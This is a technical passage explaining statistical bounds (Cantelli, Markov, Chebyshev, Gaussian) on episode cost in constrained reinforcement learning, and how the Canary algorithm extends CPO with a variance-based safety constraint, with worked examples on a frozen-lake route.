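A distribution is unimodal if its density rises to a single peak and then falls. Mercadier and Strobel show that Cantelli's bound can be multiplied by 4/9 for these distributions, as long as the limit is at least about 1.29 standard deviations above the mean. They add a constant u in the same way, but start from a two-sided inequality for unimodal distributions. For ε up to 1/6, the multiplier on the standard deviation becomes √(4/(9ε) − 1), which is about a third smaller than Cantelli's at the thresholds designers usually choose.

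The same authors compared this bound with daily stock returns from 1,748 firms. In more than 10 million 60-day windows, and as many 260-day windows, the observed 1% VaR never exceeded 6.59 standard deviations. The 60-day result is weaker than it sounds, because the worst of 60 values can't lie more than about 7.7 standard deviations from their mean, whatever their distribution. The returns looked unimodal in 96% of statistical tests but were compatible with a Gaussian in only 54%.

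Episode costs give less reason to expect a single peak. An agent that usually succeeds at low cost but sometimes fails at high cost produces two peaks. For the policy that costs 0 or 100, the unimodal bound at 100 is 4.4%, less than half the true probability of 10%. A designer who wants to use the smaller multiplier has to show that the costs have one peak, but there are few episodes in the tail, where a second peak matters most.

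Even a single-peaked distribution can have a long tail. *Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information* (2024) describes the distribution that attains the unimodal bound when the limit is far above the mean. Most episodes have the same low cost, and the costs of the rest are spread evenly over a range that extends past the limit. With the ice route's mean and variance and a limit of 25, the cost is 4.9 in 83% of episodes and anywhere from 4.9 to 35 in the rest. An agent that usually avoids every hazard but occasionally wanders among them could have costs like these.

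Assuming symmetry also tightens the bound. Ion and colleagues' version for symmetric distributions lowers the multiplier at ε = 0.02 from 7 to 5. But a cost that can't be negative and is usually small tends to be asymmetric, with a long upper tail and no lower one. *New bounds for tail risk measures* (Carnero, León and Ñíguez, 2025) instead tightens the bound on VaR using skewness and kurtosis, which measure how lopsided and how heavy-tailed a distribution is. Both depend heavily on rare large costs, so they are harder to estimate than a variance.

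### Assuming a Gaussian

The Gaussian assumption is the strongest in the table, and its errors can go either way:

| Policy and limit | Exact | Gaussian | Unimodal bound | Cantelli bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five ice tiles, ℓ = 15 | 8.1% | 13.2% | 25.9% | 44.4% |
| Five ice tiles, ℓ = 25 | 0.86% | 0.45% | 5.7% | 12.8% |
| Cost 0 (90%) or 100 (10%), ℓ = 100 | 10% | 0.13% | 4.4% | 10% |

All the figures are probabilities of reaching the limit. On the ice, the Gaussian estimate overstates the risk at a limit of 15 and understates it by about half at a limit of 25. For the policy with two possible costs, it understates the risk by a factor of 74. Cantelli's bound never understates the risk, but on the ice it is 5 to 15 times too high.

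A Gaussian is most accurate when an episode's cost is the sum of many small, nearly independent contributions. On a route of 50 ice tiles, the true VaR at ε = 0.05 is 115. The Gaussian estimate is 110, while μ + kσ with Cantelli's multiplier is 167. Accidents make these contributions dependent, because a robot that falls or gets stuck tends to keep incurring costs.

Several reinforcement learning methods nevertheless assume a Gaussian for convenience. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) did so because it needed CVaR for every data point at every update, and CVaR has a simple formula under a Gaussian. The paper acknowledged that a Gaussian has light tails, but argued that this mattered little when the collision penalty limited how low the reward could go. However, the Gaussian estimate can be far too low even when the loss is bounded, as in the last row of the table, where the cost never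 exceeds 100.

WCSAC, short for Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic, brought the approach to constrained reinforcement learning. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, train one neural network to predict the mean of the discounted cost still to come from each state and action, and another to predict its variance. They then estimate CVaR as

mean + [φ(Φ⁻¹(ε))/ε] × standard deviation,

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. Training adjusts a Lagrange multiplier by comparing this estimate with the limit. The multiplier in brackets is 2.06 at ε = 0.05. For the policy that costs 0 or 100, the formula gives a CVaR of 72, although the true value is 100. *TRC* (2023) makes the same Gaussian assumption in a trust-region method, which limits how far each update may move the policy.

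In a later paper, *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (2022), Yang, Simão and colleagues acknowledge that the Gaussian version may underestimate the cost. They add a version that learns the quantiles of the cost distribution directly. Its network takes a fraction, such as 0.95, and estimates the cost that the agent will stay below with that probability. At 0.95, training penalises an estimate that is too low 19 times as much as one that is too high by the same small amount. Averaging the upper quantiles then gives CVaR without assuming a shape for the distribution. The researchers report that both versions behaved safely when costs were Gaussian, and that the quantile version did better when they weren't. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) also learns quantiles of cost and uses CVaR to control heavy-tailed risk.

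Tangri and Calliess trained policies under the Cantelli constraint and measured how wrong a Gaussian estimate of the violation rate would have been. In EcoAnt, where a four-legged robot runs on a limited battery, the limit was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean cost. A Gaussian predicts a violation in about one episode in a billion at that distance, but the actual rate was about 2 million times higher. In PointGoal, where a robot drives to a target past hazards, the limit was 5.0 standard deviations above the mean and the actual rate was 30,000 times the Gaussian prediction.

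Cantelli's bound at those distances is 2.6% for EcoAnt and 3.8% for PointGoal, about 13 and 3.5 times the average violation rates of 0.2% and 1.1%. The comparison is unfavorable to the Gaussian estimate because training under the Cantelli constraint pushes the limit far into the tail, where a Gaussian probability is close to zero.

A Gaussian model can still produce a safe agent. Tetteh and Fleming trained their own implementation of WCSAC on four simulated walking and running tasks and measured CVaR at ε = 0.1 on 100 test episodes. The agents met the limit of 25 in all three training runs on two of the tasks, HalfCheetah and Ant. Because they used a fixed penalty weight, Tetteh and Fleming never compared the estimated CVaR with the limit during training. An agent's safety therefore depended on that weight as well as on the estimate, and they could only check whether it met the limit by running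 the test episodes.

### Why the Cantelli constraint also limits CVaR

A policy that meets the Cantelli constraint also meets the CVaR constraint at the same ε. Let A be a signal that equals 1 in the worst fraction ε of episodes and 0 in the others. (If several episodes tie at the boundary, A includes only as many as it needs.) CVaR is the mean cost of the episodes where A = 1, so

CVaR − μ = E[(C − μ)A] / ε = E[(C − μ)(A − ε)] / ε.

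The second step is valid because C − μ averages zero, so subtracting the constant ε from A changes nothing. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of the product is at most the standard deviation of C times that of A, which is √(ε(1 − ε)). Dividing by ε gives

CVaR ≤ μ + σ√((1 − ε)/ε) = μ + kσ.

So μ + kσ ≤ ℓ implies CVaR ≤ ℓ, which implies the chance constraint. With a limit of 15, the all-ice route meets the chance constraint once ε reaches 8.1%, the CVaR constraint at about 36%, and the Cantelli constraint only at 44.4%.

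These results come from finance and robust optimisation. Tangri and Calliess rely on El Ghaoui, Oks and Oustry (2003) and on Zymler and colleagues, who studied the worst VaR and CVaR compatible with a given mean and variance. Both worst cases equal μ + kσ. A designer who knows only the mean and variance therefore can't guarantee the chance constraint without also guaranteeing the stricter CVaR constraint. The advantage of the Cantelli constraint over CVaR is that the mean and variance can be easier to estimate when ε is small.

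### Cheap episodes can count against a policy

Variance measures distance from the mean in both directions, so an unusually low-cost episode raises it just as an unusually high-cost one does. Suppose ℓ = 20 and ε = 0.02, which gives k = 7. A policy that costs 0 or 10 with equal probability has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, so it scores 5 + 7 × 5 = 40 and fails. A policy that always costs 10 scores 10 and passes. The first policy fails even though it never costs more than the second and neither can reach 20.

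The failing policy could pass by incurring unnecessary cost in its good episodes. If they cost 6.67 instead of 0, the mean rises to 8.33, the standard deviation falls to 1.67 and the score drops to 20. CVaR doesn't have this fault, because raising an episode's cost can never lower CVaR.

The effect of a small change in one group of episodes shows when this happens. Raising the cost of episodes that currently cost c changes μ + kσ in proportion to

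1 + k(c − μ)/σ,

which is negative when c is below μ − σ/k. On the all-ice route at ε = 0.05, that point is 5.96. Episodes without a slip cost 2.5 and make up 59% of the total, so making them slightly more expensive would bring the route closer to meeting the constraint.

An agent that also earns reward gains nothing by incurring needless cost, and the constraint has no effect on a policy that already meets it comfortably. But when the constraint is tight during training, an update may reduce the spread of costs by eliminating low-cost episodes instead of high-cost ones. A designer can detect this by checking both ends of the cost distribution.

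### Using the fact that costs aren't negative

Safety costs are usually zero or positive, which Cantelli's inequality doesn't take into account. For such costs, Markov's inequality bounds the violation probability using the mean alone:

P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ μ/ℓ.

A policy with μ ≤ εℓ therefore meets the chance constraint whatever its variance. Suppose ℓ = 100 and ε = 0.05, and a policy's episodes cost 0 except for one in 1,000, which costs 1,000. The mean cost is 1, so Markov's bound is 1% and the policy passes the Markov constraint. The variance is 999, so Cantelli's bound is 9.2% and it fails the Cantelli constraint.

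Markov's bound is smaller than Cantelli's exactly when σ² > μ(ℓ − μ). In that case, the lower cost in Cantelli's worst-case distribution, μ − σ²/(ℓ − μ), is negative, so a non-negative cost can't have that distribution. Tangri and Calliess cite Bertsimas and Popescu's *Optimal Inequalities in Probability Theory* (2005) for this refinement. The smaller of the two bounds is the tightest possible for a non-negative cost given only its mean and variance.

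A designer can therefore accept a policy that passes either test. The Markov test is rarely easier to pass, because at ε = 0.02 it requires a mean cost of no more than 2% of the limit. On the all-ice route with ℓ = 25, Markov's bound is 30% and Cantelli's is 12.8%.

### Limiting larger overshoots

Unlike the chance constraint alone, the Cantelli constraint also limits large overshoots, because a policy that meets it has to keep its variance small. If costs are non-negative, a cost of m times the limit is at least m times as far above the mean as the limit itself. Applying Cantelli's inequality at that distance gives

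P(C ≥ mℓ) ≤ 1 / (1 + k²m²).

At ε = 0.05, k² is 19, so a policy that meets the Cantelli constraint reaches 2ℓ in at most 1.3% of episodes and 10ℓ in at most 0.05%. The CVaR constraint also limits large overshoots, but less tightly. If the worst 5% of episodes average no more than ℓ, at most 2.5% of all episodes can reach 2ℓ and at most 0.5% can reach 10ℓ.

The policy that costs 1,000 once in 1,000 episodes easily meets a 5% chance constraint with a limit of 100. Its CVaR is only 20, since the single cost of 1,000 is averaged over the worst 50 episodes. But it fails the Cantelli constraint because that rare cost is ten times the limit. Rejecting the policy is worth the lost reward only if a cost of 1,000 would be much worse than a cost slightly over 100.

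### An earlier use on the worst moment of an episode

Two years before Canary, *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of bound to limit the highest cost at any single step. Such a limit suits a self-driving car, which must never get too close to a pedestrian, whatever its average distance over the journey.

The highest cost in an episode isn't a sum, but they turn it into one by adding the running maximum to the state. At each step, the agent incurs only the amount by which the cost exceeds the previous maximum. Costs of 2, 5, 3 and 6 become increments of 2, 3, 0 and 1, which add up to the maximum, 6. An earlier method called SCPO limited only the mean of this maximum. Zhao and colleagues add a multiple of its variance, requiring

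mean + κ × variance ≤ w,

where w is the limit on cost at any step and κ is a multiplier that the designer chooses.

Zhao and colleagues replace the standard deviation in the Cantelli constraint with the variance. Putting λ = κσ² into Cantelli's inequality gives a violation bound of 1/(1 + κ²σ²), which depends on the policy's variance. With κ = 4.36, the bound is 5% if the variance is 1 but 84% if the variance is 0.01. They therefore state their guarantee in terms of the smallest variance that any policy can have. If that variance is close to zero, the guaranteed bound is close to 100% unless κ is very large.

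The required margin also depends on the units when it is κ times the variance. If costs are in metres and the variance is 1, a κ of 4.36 requires a margin of 4.36 metres. If the same costs are in centimetres, the variance is 10,000 and the margin is 43,600 centimetres, or 436 metres. A designer who reuses the constraint from Zhao and colleagues therefore has to choose κ again for each cost scale. If the margin is instead a multiple of the standard deviation, the multiplier depends only on ε and the margin is the same in any unit. Zhao and colleagues report high rewards and fewer safety violations than existing methods in simulated robot locomotion tasks.

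## Estimating the constraint from sampled episodes

The Cantelli constraint, μ + kσ ≤ ℓ, uses the true mean and variance of episode cost, but a designer can only estimate them from a batch of sampled episodes. The variance is the mean of the squared cost minus the square of the mean cost:

σ² = E[C²] − μ².

A training algorithm therefore needs estimates of μ and E[C²]. It also needs their gradients, which show how a change in the policy would alter them. Write Z for the sum Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) over an episode, which appeared earlier in the gradient of the violation probability. Putting C or C² in place of the indicator in that formula gives

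∇μ = E[C · Z] and ∇E[C²] = E[C² · Z].

Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012), in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, used these to express the gradient of the variance:

∇σ² = E[C² · Z] − 2μ · E[C · Z].

Tamar and colleagues wanted to maximise expected total reward while keeping its variance below a limit, but the same formula applies to costs. The problem is still hard to solve exactly when the limit is on variance instead of probability. They cite a proof by Mannor and Tsitsiklis that the variance-limited problem is as hard as subset-sum, a standard NP-hard problem, so they settle for locally optimal policies.

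### Writing the squared cost as a sum over steps

Most reinforcement learning algorithms need a quantity that is a sum over steps. Episode cost has this form, but its square doesn't appear to. Tangri and Calliess give it this form by keeping track of y, the cost so far. When the agent incurs a cost c, the total rises from y to y + c, and its square rises by

(y + c)² − y² = c² + 2yc.

Since y starts at 0 and ends at C, these increases add up to C². An episode with costs of 1, 2 and 3 has a total of 6, and the increases add up to 36:

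| Step | Cost c | Cost so far y | c² + 2yc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |

The same cost adds more to the square when the total is already larger, so the state has to include y. On the frozen lake, slipping on an ice tile costs 10.5. The slip adds 120.75 to the squared cost if the agent's cost so far is 0.5, but 330.75 if the agent has already slipped once and its cost so far is 10.5, so the increase can't be determined from the tile alone.

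If the designer discounts later costs by a factor γ per step, y becomes the discounted cost so far and the increase at step t becomes γᵗ(γᵗc² + 2yc). This increase depends on γᵗ, so the state must also include γᵗ. Tangri and Calliess include it in their general method, but their experiments use undiscounted costs, so γᵗ is always 1.

Canary trains three critics to estimate the reward still to come, the cost still to come, and the sum of c² + 2yc still to come. If G is the cost still to come, the last sum equals (y + G)² − y² = 2yG + G². If the agent slips on the first tile of the all-ice route, y = 10.5. Over the remaining four tiles, G has a mean of 6 and a mean square of 72, so the correct estimate of the sum is 2 × 10.5 × 6 + 72 = 198. If the agent doesn't slip, the correct estimate is 78.

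The algorithm compares these estimates with what happens next to work out which actions raised the squared cost. Canary uses its critics only for the gradients, and estimates μ and E[C²] by averaging over the batch.

Tamar and colleagues also give a recursion for the variance that leaves out y, provided the policy doesn't depend on y. The variance of the cost from a given state is the variance introduced by the next step plus the average variance from the state that follows. On the all-ice route, this gives the same variance of 45 as before. When the transition probabilities are known, the recursion is a set of linear equations. But a good policy for a chance constraint often depends on the cost so far, and then the recursion must include y.

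### Why the squared mean needs two episodes

The remaining term, μ², has no per-step form even with y in the state. It is the mean of C · C′, where C and C′ are the costs of two independent episodes. Using the same episode twice gives C², whose mean is E[C²], so the estimated variance would always be zero. The gradient of μ² is 2μ∇μ. *Mean-Variance Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Dynamic Financial Investment* (2020) explains that an unbiased estimate of this gradient also needs two different episodes, one for each factor, which is known as the double-sampling problem.

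A designer who collects episodes in batches can use half of each batch to estimate μ and the other half to estimate ∇μ, although each estimate is noisier than one from the whole batch. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) argues that sampling enough whole episodes is sufficient for this double sampling, whereas some earlier work held that it requires a simulator that can draw two next states from the same state.

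Tamar and colleagues' algorithm updates the policy after every episode, so it has no batch to split. It keeps running estimates of the mean and variance and changes them faster than the policy, so that they have nearly settled before the policy moves much. Tamar and colleagues proved that the algorithm converges to a local optimum of the reward minus a penalty for excess variance. In a simulated portfolio test, the agent could invest in an asset that paid more but might default. The policy with a variance limit took less risk and earned less than the policy trained on reward alone.

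Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh (2013) used an actor-critic method that changes the policy's parameters slightly at random to estimate the gradient. *Variance-Constrained Actor-Critic Algorithms for Discounted and Average Reward MDPs* (2014) treats problems with discounted rewards and problems where the goal is the average reward per step. Xie and colleagues (2018), in *A Block Coordinate Ascent Algorithm for Mean-Variance Optimization*, removed the product by introducing an extra number m:

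μ² = max over m of (2mμ − m²).

The maximum is at m = μ. With m fixed, the expression is linear in μ, so a single episode gives an unbiased estimate. The algorithm alternates between improving m and improving the policy, much as the CVaR methods learn η alongside the policy.

Canary uses the batch average μ̂ in place of μ. Because μ̂ varies around μ, μ̂² overestimates μ² by σ²/N on average, where N is the number of episodes. In the squared form of the constraint, (1/ε − 1)σ² − (ℓ − μ)² ≤ 0, this lowers the left-hand side by σ²/(εN) on average, so the policy looks slightly safer than it is. For the all-ice route with ℓ = 15 and ε = 0.05, the left-hand side is 799, and a batch of 50 episodes understates it by 18 on average, or about 2%. A designer can remove this bias by adding the sample variance divided by εN.

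The error in μ̂ matters more for the gradient, where it is about as large as the ordinary sampling noise. Tangri and Calliess show that, under one further assumption about the size of the costs, this error doesn't reduce the rate at which the estimate improves with more episodes.

### Which episodes carry information

Estimates of the indicator, CVaR and Cantelli constraints use different episodes from the same batch. Write f for the share of episodes whose cost is above zero. With p = 0.01, ε = 0.02 and f = 1, a batch of 1,000 episodes divides up like this:

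| Constraint | Episodes that contribute | Share | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Cost above ℓ | p | 10 |
| CVaR | Worst fraction ε | ε | 20 |
| Cantelli | Cost above zero | f | 1,000 |

Tangri and Calliess compare the methods by relative variance, which is the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. An estimate of p based on about ten violations has a relative variance of about 0.1, so its standard error is 31% of p. They prove that, up to constants, the relative variance of the constraint value is 1/(pN) for the indicator, 1/(εN) for CVaR and 1/(fN) for Cantelli. The same rates apply to the gradient. A designer who lowers ε must also lower p, but f can stay the same, so only the Cantelli estimate keeps its relative precision.

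The result applies to non-negative costs and unbiased estimates made without a critic. It rests on four assumptions:

- The cost limit and the VaR are both positive, and the probability that an episode costs exactly the VaR is zero.
- Among the episodes that contribute, the mean square of their contributions is at most K times the square of their mean, where K is a constant that doesn't depend on p, ε or f.
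- The terms in C and C² that make up the Cantelli constraint don't nearly cancel.
- The part of each constraint value that comes from sampling stays roughly in proportion to the whole value. For the two Cantelli moments, contributions must also vary between episodes.

They measured the effect on IcyLake, their frozen-lake environment, with 30 random seeds. As ε fell, the relative variance of both the constraint value and the gradient rose for the indicator and CVaR constraints but stayed flat for the Cantelli constraint. The gradient estimates used critics, so the pattern also holds in a setting that the proof doesn't cover. But no single step on IcyLake costs more than 1, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents that can incur a very large cost in a single step.

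The absolute error in kσ also grows as ε shrinks, even though the relative error stays the same. With 1,000 episodes on the all-ice route, the standard error of the estimated σ is about 2.7% of σ, whatever ε is. The constraint multiplies σ by k, which rises from 4.36 at ε = 0.05 to 9.95 at ε = 0.01, so the standard error of kσ rises from 0.8 to 1.8 in units of cost.

### When the extra episodes don't help

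If f ≤ ε, the VaR is zero and CVaR also uses every episode with a non-zero cost, so the Cantelli constraint has no advantage. This matters little, because p can't exceed f, so the policy already meets the chance constraint. A small advantage matters more when f is slightly above ε. With f = 0.03 and ε = 0.02, the Cantelli estimate uses 30 episodes in 1,000, compared with 20 for CVaR.

The constants can matter as much as the rates. For the all-ice route with ℓ = 15, ε = 0.05 and 1,000 episodes, the standard error of each constraint value, as a percentage of that value, is:

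| Constraint | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Indicator | 27% |
| CVaR | 6.8% |
| Cantelli, squared form | 6.2% |

The Cantelli estimate is barely more precise than the CVaR estimate, even though it uses all 1,000 episodes. Two of the assumptions hold poorly on this route. The terms in C and C² are −2,025 and 1,924, so they almost cancel, and many episodes cost exactly the VaR of 22.5. (These percentages also depend on how far each constraint value is from zero. At the boundary the true value is zero, so the relative variance is infinite for every method.)

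CVaR can become easier to estimate as ε falls. Tangri and Calliess give the example of a cost spread evenly between 0 and 1. As ε shrinks, the VaR approaches 1 and the range of costs above it shrinks towards zero. If the policy stays a fixed distance from the limit, the relative variance of the CVaR constraint value also falls towards zero, but the gradient still gets noisier. The fourth assumption excludes this example.

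Rare, very large costs are a more serious problem. Suppose that an episode costs 10 with probability 0.97 and 200 with probability 0.03, and that ℓ = 100 and ε = 0.02. The policy breaks the chance constraint because 3% of its episodes exceed the limit. Its true mean is 15.7 and its true standard deviation is 32.4, so μ + kσ is 243, far above the Cantelli constraint's limit of 100.

A batch of 50 episodes has a 0.97⁵⁰, or 22%, chance of containing no episodes with cost 200. The estimated mean is then 10 and the estimated variance is zero, so the policy easily satisfies the estimated constraint. If the batch contains exactly one episode with cost 200, the estimate of μ + kσ rises to 202.

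Every episode here has a non-zero cost, so f = 1 and all 50 count as informative. But the episodes that cost 200 contribute 93% of E[C²], so the estimate depends almost entirely on 3% of the batch. The assumption about K hides this. For the squared cost, K must be at least 28.5 in this example, and about 1/q for a large cost with a small probability q. K therefore can't stay constant as accidents become rarer, and the stable rate of 1/(fN) no longer follows.

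The other constraints do no better on the same batches. The policy also passes the CVaR constraint whenever the batch contains no 200s, which happens in 22% of batches. It passes in 56% of batches when violations are counted, because one violation in 50 episodes is exactly 2%, which still meets the threshold.

Squaring also makes the gradient noisy, since an episode that costs 200 has 400 times the weight of one that costs 10. *An Alternative to Variance* (2023) reports that the squared term makes gradient estimates sensitive to the numerical scale of the returns. It proposes limiting the Gini deviation instead, which is half the average absolute difference between two independent returns. However, Cantelli's inequality uses the variance, so replacing the variance with the Gini deviation loses the bound.

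Batches in training can be smaller than 50 episodes. Tangri and Calliess ran 20 copies of PointGoal for 125 steps each between updates, so each batch had 2,500 steps. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, as it can in the Safety-Gymnasium version, that is equivalent to two and a half episodes. The critics retain some information from earlier batches, but Canary estimates μ and E[C²] from the current batch.

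### Chebyshev bounds with estimated moments

Cantelli's inequality guarantees nothing when a designer puts estimates in place of the true mean and variance. Saw, Yang and Mo (1984) found a version of Chebyshev's inequality that does allow for estimates. Stellato, Van Parys and Goulart (2015), in *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance*, state it as follows. Let μ̂ and σ̂ be the mean and standard deviation of N independent episodes, and let C′ be the cost of one more. Then for any λ > 0,

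P(|C′ − μ̂| ≥ λσ̂) ≤ (1/(N + 1)) · ⌊(N + 1)(N² − 1 + Nλ²) / (N²λ²)⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. Without the rounding, the right-hand side is almost exactly 1/λ² + 1/N. Chebyshev's bound with known moments is 1/λ², so estimating them adds about 1/N.

The proof treats the new episode and the other N as one set. In any set of N + 1 costs, at most a fraction 1/m² can be m or more of the set's standard deviations from the set's mean. The new episode is equally likely to be any member of the set, so the probability that its cost is that far from the mean is at most 1/m². The rest of the formula converts this distance into one measured from μ̂ in units of σ̂, which are both calculated without the new episode. The formula includes rounding because the number of episodes that far from the mean must be a whole number.

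For ε = 0.02, Chebyshev's multiplier is 7.07 with known moments, 7.12 with moments estimated from 100 episodes, and 7.21 with moments estimated from 50. The bound with estimated moments can't fall below 1/(N + 1), because the new episode could be the most extreme of the N + 1, so a threshold of 0.02 needs at least 49 sampled episodes. The bound is two-sided, so it also holds for the high-cost side alone. Applying Cantelli's inequality to the N + 1 costs instead gives a one-sided version, with 1/(1 + m²) in place of 1/m².

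It may seem odd that 50 episodes need so little extra margin when 22% of such batches miss the large cost entirely. The explanation is that the probability in the bound covers the batch and the new episode together. In the example, the new episode goes above μ̂ + 7.21σ̂ only if the batch contains no 200s and the new episode costs 200. This happens in 0.22 × 0.03 = 0.65% of cases, well below 2%. But a designer who happens to draw a batch without any 200s gets a threshold of 10, and the next episode exceeds it with probability 3%. (Stellato and colleagues assume that the sample variance is not zero, so their theorem formally excludes this batch.)

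Stellato and colleagues extend the bound to several quantities at once, such as an agent's collisions and its energy use. With n quantities, the bound approaches n/λ² instead of 1/λ² as the number of sampled episodes grows. For two quantities and ε = 0.02, the multiplier λ rises from 7.07 to 10.

A designer may want 95% confidence that the true μ + kσ is below ℓ, which is a stronger guarantee than one that holds on average over batches. This is impossible without an upper limit on the cost, because a rare enough cost can be missing from any batch and still be large enough to break the constraint. Hoeffding's inequality gives such a guarantee when costs are bounded, but it can be very loose. If costs can't exceed 200, then with 1,000 episodes and 95% confidence it adds 1,548 to the estimate of E[C²], whose true value in the example is only 1,297.

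All these bounds also assume independent episodes from one fixed policy. During training, the algorithm uses a batch to choose its next policy, and bounds computed from that batch don't apply to the cost of the next policy's episodes. A designer who wants to rely on the bounds has to draw new episodes after training ends.

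## Updating the policy under the Cantelli constraint

Canary updates the policy once per batch of episodes. It extends Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an earlier algorithm for limits on expected cost. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) designed CPO to keep the policy close to its limit throughout training.

### How CPO takes a step

CPO has to predict the cost of a new policy from episodes that the old policy produced, and it does this with advantages. The cost advantage of an action is the extra cost the agent can expect from taking that action now instead of following its policy. On the frozen lake, a policy that takes ice half the time has an average cost of 1.75 per tile, so ice has an advantage of −0.25 and snow has an advantage of +0.25. CPO predicts the new policy's mean cost by starting with the old policy's mean cost and adding the average advantage of the new policy's actions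 at each state the old policy visited.

This prediction is exact on the lake, because the choice between ice and snow doesn't affect which tile comes next. In most environments a new policy also visits different states, and the prediction becomes less accurate the more the new policy differs from the old one.

CPO therefore limits each update to a trust region, where the KL divergence between the old and new policies, averaged over visited states, stays below a radius δ. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. With δ = 0.01, the value Tangri and Calliess use, a policy that takes ice with probability 50% can move to about 43% or 57% in one update.

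Within such a small region, CPO treats reward and cost as linear in the parameter change s and KL divergence as quadratic. It then solves

maximise g · s, subject to c + b · s ≤ 0 and ½ sᵀHs ≤ δ,

where g is the gradient of the reward, b is the gradient of the cost, c is the current cost minus its limit, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence. With one constraint, the answer has a formula. H has a row for every parameter of the policy, so inverting it is impractical for a neural network. CPO uses the conjugate gradient method, which approximates H⁻¹g using only products of H with vectors.

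### One Canary iteration

Canary replaces CPO's single cost constraint with two, B ≤ 0 and μ ≤ ℓ, where

B = (1/ε − 1)σ² − (ℓ − μ)²

is the squared form of the Cantelli constraint. One iteration goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy, recording the cost so far as part of the state. In EcoAnt, 20 copies of the environment run for 100 steps each.
2. Use the three critics to estimate each action's advantage for reward, cost and squared cost.
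3. Average C and C² over the batch and compute B.
4. Compute the gradients of the reward, of μ and of B.
5. Solve the linearised problem for a proposed step.
6. Backtrack. If the full step breaks a constraint or the KL limit when checked on the batch, multiply it by 0.8 and check again, up to ten times. The shortest step tried is 11% of the original.
7. Refit the critics to the new data.

The gradient of B combines the gradients of the two moments:

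∇B = (1/ε − 1)∇E[C²] + 2(ℓ − μ/ε)∇μ.

The coefficient of ∇μ is negative whenever μ is above εℓ, but B can still rise with the mean because E[C²] rises too. For the all-ice route with ℓ = 15 and ε = 0.05, the coefficient is −270. Adding a small amount to every episode's cost raises E[C²] at 2μ = 15 times the rate of μ, which contributes 19 × 15 = 285, so B rises at a net rate of 15.

With two constraints, the best step may be at the limit of neither, one or both. Canary computes the candidate for each case, discards those that break a constraint, and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. This takes three conjugate gradient calculations, one for each gradient.

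### Why the mean needs its own constraint

Because B squares ℓ − μ, a policy with a mean cost far above the limit can satisfy B ≤ 0, and training on B alone can produce such a policy. Suppose ℓ = 15, ε = 0.05 and σ = 5. A policy with a mean of 20 has B = 450. Lowering the mean to 15 raises B to 475, while raising it to 36.8 lowers B to zero. An algorithm that minimized B by gradient descent from this starting point would keep raising the mean cost, making the agent more dangerous, until the constraint appeared to hold.

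The result is about as bad as it could be. Applying Cantelli's inequality to unusually low costs shows that when μ > ℓ,

P(C > ℓ) ≥ (μ − ℓ)² / (σ² + (μ − ℓ)²).

If B is also zero or negative, the right-hand side is at least 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, at least 95% of episodes exceed the limit, although the designer asked for at most 5%.

The first version of the algorithm dealt with this by switching to an ordinary constraint on the mean when the mean was too high. Only one constraint applies at a time, so an update that starts with the mean just below ℓ can push it above ℓ. B does little to prevent this, because at a mean of 14.9, adding a small amount to every episode's cost raises B by only 0.2 times that amount.

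The September 2026 version imposes both constraints on every normal update. It also has a rule for cases where no step inside the trust region can meet them. Canary first calculates the lowest mean that it predicts one update can reach. It then calculates the lowest B it can reach while keeping the predicted mean at or below ℓ. These two numbers decide the update:

| What one update can reach | What the update does |
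|---|---|
| Mean stays above ℓ | Lowers the mean as far as possible |
| Mean at most ℓ, but B stays above 0 | Lowers B as far as possible, keeping the mean at most ℓ |
| Mean at most ℓ and B at most 0 | Raises reward within both constraints |

Lowering the mean takes priority because a low B does not limit the probability of a high-cost episode while the mean is above ℓ. The choice of update depends on what a single step can achieve, so a policy whose mean is slightly too high can still lower B or raise reward immediately if the same step brings its mean down to ℓ. The two recovery updates, one lowering the mean and the other lowering B, ignore reward. CPO has a similar recovery step for its single constraint.

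A policy that takes ice with the same probability x at each of the lake's five tiles shows how recovery proceeds. With ℓ = 15 and ε = 0.05,

B = −25 + 853.75x − 30x²,

so the Cantelli constraint allows at most 2.9% ice. At 50% ice the mean is 8.75, well below the limit, but B is 394. One update can reduce the ice probability only to 43%, which lowers B by about 58, so Canary makes a recovery update. With exact estimates and no backtracking, eight recovery updates bring the policy to 3.4% ice. The ninth can reach the boundary, so reward counts again. If ice earns more than snow, the policy then stops at 2.9%.

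### The worst-case theorem

The constraints in each update apply to predictions. Tangri and Calliess extend CPO's analysis to bound how far the true values can exceed the limits after a normal update:

B after the update ≤ K · [ (1/ε − 1)Δ₂ + 2ℓΔ₁ + (2Δ₁/ε)(μ + Δ₁/(1 − γ)) ],

mean after the update ≤ ℓ + KΔ₁,

with K = √(2δ) · γ/(1 − γ)².

Here γ is the discount factor for costs, μ is the mean cost before the update, and K is a new constant, unrelated to the one in the assumptions about estimates. Δ₁ measures how much the update changes the agent's behaviour in terms of cost. It is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions. Δ₂ is the same quantity for the squared cost.

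The three terms in the brackets correspond to the three predictions that make up B. The first covers the error in E[C²], the second covers the error in the mean, and the third covers the error in μ², which Canary predicts by squaring its prediction of the mean. The first and third terms contain a factor of 1/ε, so the bound gets looser as the violation threshold gets stricter.

K multiplies every term in the theorem's bound on the constraint violation, and it is about 1,400 when γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01. In the lake example, an update from 50% ice to 43% has Δ₁ = 0.035, so the theorem allows the mean to end up 49.5 above the limit of 15. The update actually raises the mean by 0.18, exactly as predicted. Reducing K to 1 would require a trust region radius δ about two million times smaller, and training would make very little progress.

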